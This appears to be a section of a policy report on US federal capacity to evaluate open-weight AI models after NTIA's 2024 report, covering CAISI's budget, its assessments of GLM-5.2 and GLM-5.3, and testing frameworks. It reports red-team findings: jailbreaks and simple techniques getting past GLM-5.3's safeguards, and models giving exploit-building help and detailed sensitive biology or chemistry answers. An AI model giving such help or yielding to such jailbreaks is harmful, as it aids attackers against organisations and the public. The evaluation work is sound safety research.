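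There is better evidence for other sources of these ideas. NTIA had already asked about closed models and other technologies in its request for comment, and the report's discussion of societal risks quotes a definition of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues. Of the passages in endnote 30, CDT's is the closest to NTIA's test because it includes smaller models. None of them includes an explicit, separate comparison with weights that are already public, which NTIA may have added itself.

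The recommendations on capacity also came partly from earlier government work. In its March 2024 report on AI accountability, NTIA had called independent audits and evaluations central to holding AI developers to account. The executive order had started the hiring drive that NTIA wanted to continue, and the US AI Safety Institute was already planning to test leading models. NTIA would probably have made much the same recommendations even if FAS had not commented.

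The case that FAS influenced NTIA would be stronger if NTIA's report repeated a proposal specific to FAS, or if an official said they had used the comment. The known recommendations are too general to count as specific to FAS.

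## Has the government since built the capacity and evidence that FAS called for?

The government has built some of the capacity and evidence that FAS called for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, now tests leading open-weight models within weeks of their release and estimates how far they trail closed ones. But CAISI has little money and no permanent director. Its tests mostly compare models with each other and provide much less evidence of how much a model increases the harm people could do.

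### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended its requirement that developers of the largest models report to the government, and removed the basis for the hiring drive that NTIA had wanted to continue. NTIA had written its recommendations for President Biden, so the new administration was not obliged to follow them.

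Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. The next month, the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-weight models and left decisions about releasing weights to developers. This is close to NTIA's conclusion that restrictions were not yet warranted, but the plan had no process like NTIA's for deciding when they would be. The plan also directed CAISI to work with leading American developers.

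In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as spreading American AI at home and abroad, deploying it securely, protecting it from adversaries, and tracking competition with China. This mandate is broader and more commercial than the one NTIA had in mind. By October, CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) noted.

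### Budget and independence

Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's own figure for CAISI is $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding to $28 million in 2027, partly for testing cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysing leading Chinese models. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. The presentation gives no staff number for CAISI.

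The increase would be substantial, but in November 2026 CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI had also lost two directors since April, one within days of being hired, and the head of NIST was filling in.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. This arrangement could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money, but it could also make unwelcome findings easier to suppress. CAISI would be more secure if Congress put it into law and authorised its funding. Roll Call's *Federal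 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee advanced a bill to do so in June.

The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That seems overstated, since CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model in September and draft guidance in late November. But the model assessments that NIST lists from June 2025 onward are of Chinese models, so the public can learn little from them about American ones.

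### A worked example: GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so the results did not depend on Z.ai's cooperation.

The table gives some of the scores as percentages. The closed models are Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an earlier Chinese open-weight model.

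| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | not tested |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |

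GLM-5.2 was close to the closed models on science questions but well behind on the practical tasks. ExploitBench, the benchmark most relevant to misuse, scores a model on how far it gets towards a working attack on each of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

In CAISI's separate tests of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of help without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

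This design covers only part of marginal risk. CAISI compared an open-weight model with closed ones and, on most tests, with an open-weight model that people could already download. Those comparisons correspond roughly to two of NTIA's three conditions. But CAISI had no group of people working with only a search engine, so it could not measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model. It also did not examine whether existing defences would stop the attacks.

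The capability scores are also a poor guide to what an attacker could obtain. To measure the closed models' full abilities, CAISI turned off their protective systems, such as filters, which ordinary users cannot do. An attacker targeting a browser may therefore get more from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger closed model that blocks the request. A better test of marginal risk would compare the open model without safeguards to the closed models as the public can use them. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it acknowledged that its safeguard results were a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. That omission probably made little difference for exploit development, because the model never refused those requests, but it could matter much more for biology.

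### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

CAISI estimates the gap by treating models as students and test questions as an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then looks for the earlier closed model with a similar ability. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) converted abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek V4 solves half.

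In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old. The difference came partly from tests that CAISI kept private, so developers could not have trained for them. CAISI had also committed to its set of tests in advance. This is a good argument for government capacity, because anyone relying on the developer's figures would have thought DeepSeek had almost caught up. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has since added a platform that grades models on exclusive data.

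The gap looked shorter by the time GLM-5.2 was released. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. These are comparisons of particular models, so they do not establish a steady trend. They also leave out the time each closed model's developer had it before public release.

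A four-month gap is at most half as long as Stability AI estimated in 2024, and a study that takes as long as RAND's could not be finished in that time. CAISI works much faster, but NIST released CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the weights became available to download.

### Evidence of added cyber risk

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, provides the best recent evidence on cyberattacks. The company announced it in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

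Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past those controls on GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic had first announced that ability about five months before the study in Mythos Preview, a model it had given only to selected defenders.

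This measures marginal risk more closely than CAISI's table does, because it compares what attackers can get from an open model with what they can get from a closed one in normal use. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they noted that defenders can benefit too. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also compared GLM-5.3 only with its own models, and an attacker might find another closed model easier to trick.

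Other testers support the claim about capability. CAISI's September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues cite, also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Succeeding once is a lenient standard, and the model never completed the other ten scenarios, but an attacker with the weights can keep trying without the developer noticing.

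The evidence of a real increase in cyber risk is now much stronger than it was when NTIA reported in 2024, at least for people who could not get past a closed model's safeguards. These tests have not shown how many more attacks would succeed against real organisations.

### Chemistry and biology

The federal evidence on chemical and biological weapons is weaker. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so a model could do badly by confidently giving useless instructions.

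CAISI also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. About 30 leading models typically got half of them right, and the best got 67 percent, FedScoop reported. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. Scale describes the benchmark as a way to study how much help a novice could get. To use a correct answer, though, a novice would also have to understand it, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

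NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) may help to fill this gap. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. NIST announced the draft on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Federal guidance on measuring uplift is therefore still unfinished more than two and a half years after NTIA's consultation closed.

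### Monitoring, and the exemption for open models

CAISI's work comes closest to the continuous monitoring that NTIA proposed. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that November. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and examined Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By repeating similar tests, CAISI is in effect tracking NTIA's "policymaking runway". But its assessments of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 set no threshold for government action, and there is no public sign that any agency maintains NTIA's wider portfolio of risks and planned responses.

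The administration created something like a threshold for closed models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up classified tests of cyber capabilities. If a model scores highly enough, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first release to trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary.

The framework that officials presented in August exempted open-weight models from American companies, Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies had published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that the restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems, Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*.

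The exemption makes some sense. If the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, an American one that is no more capable adds little risk, and tests of closed models give warning of what is coming. But this no longer holds once an American company publishes weights more capable than those already available. That release would be irreversible, which makes it an odd one to exempt. A voluntary test before release would also be much less burdensome than the restrictions the companies feared.

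The White House may have reconsidered. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the administration was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its AI testing framework. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not check its terms.

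None of this would apply to Chinese developers, who do not need American permission to publish. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

### What FAS has said since

FAS has kept asking the government to build capacity. In May 2026 it finished an 18-month project on AI and global security with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. In the announcement, *Federation of American Scientists, Future of Life Institute Present Converging Risks Report* (2026), FAS chief science officer Jedidah Isler called for "building government capacity, coordination, and translation infrastructure now". The project assessed threats, vulnerabilities and consequences together, while CAISI's published tests mostly concern threats.

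FAS has also become more specific about who should do the testing. A memo by one of its policy fellows, in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, criticises Executive Order 14409 for giving the National Security Agency (NSA) director both a role in setting the classified standards and the final decision on which models meet them. The memo argues that without outside checks, the agency could miss a dangerous model or needlessly delay a harmless one. Developers may also decline to take part if they cannot tell whether the government treats them equally.

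The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and report to the NSA, which would still make the decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and AI companies do not fund them. The memo also calls for NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. These changes would make the results more credible, though the tests would stay classified and developers could still refuse. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year, roughly three to seven times what CAISI receives now.
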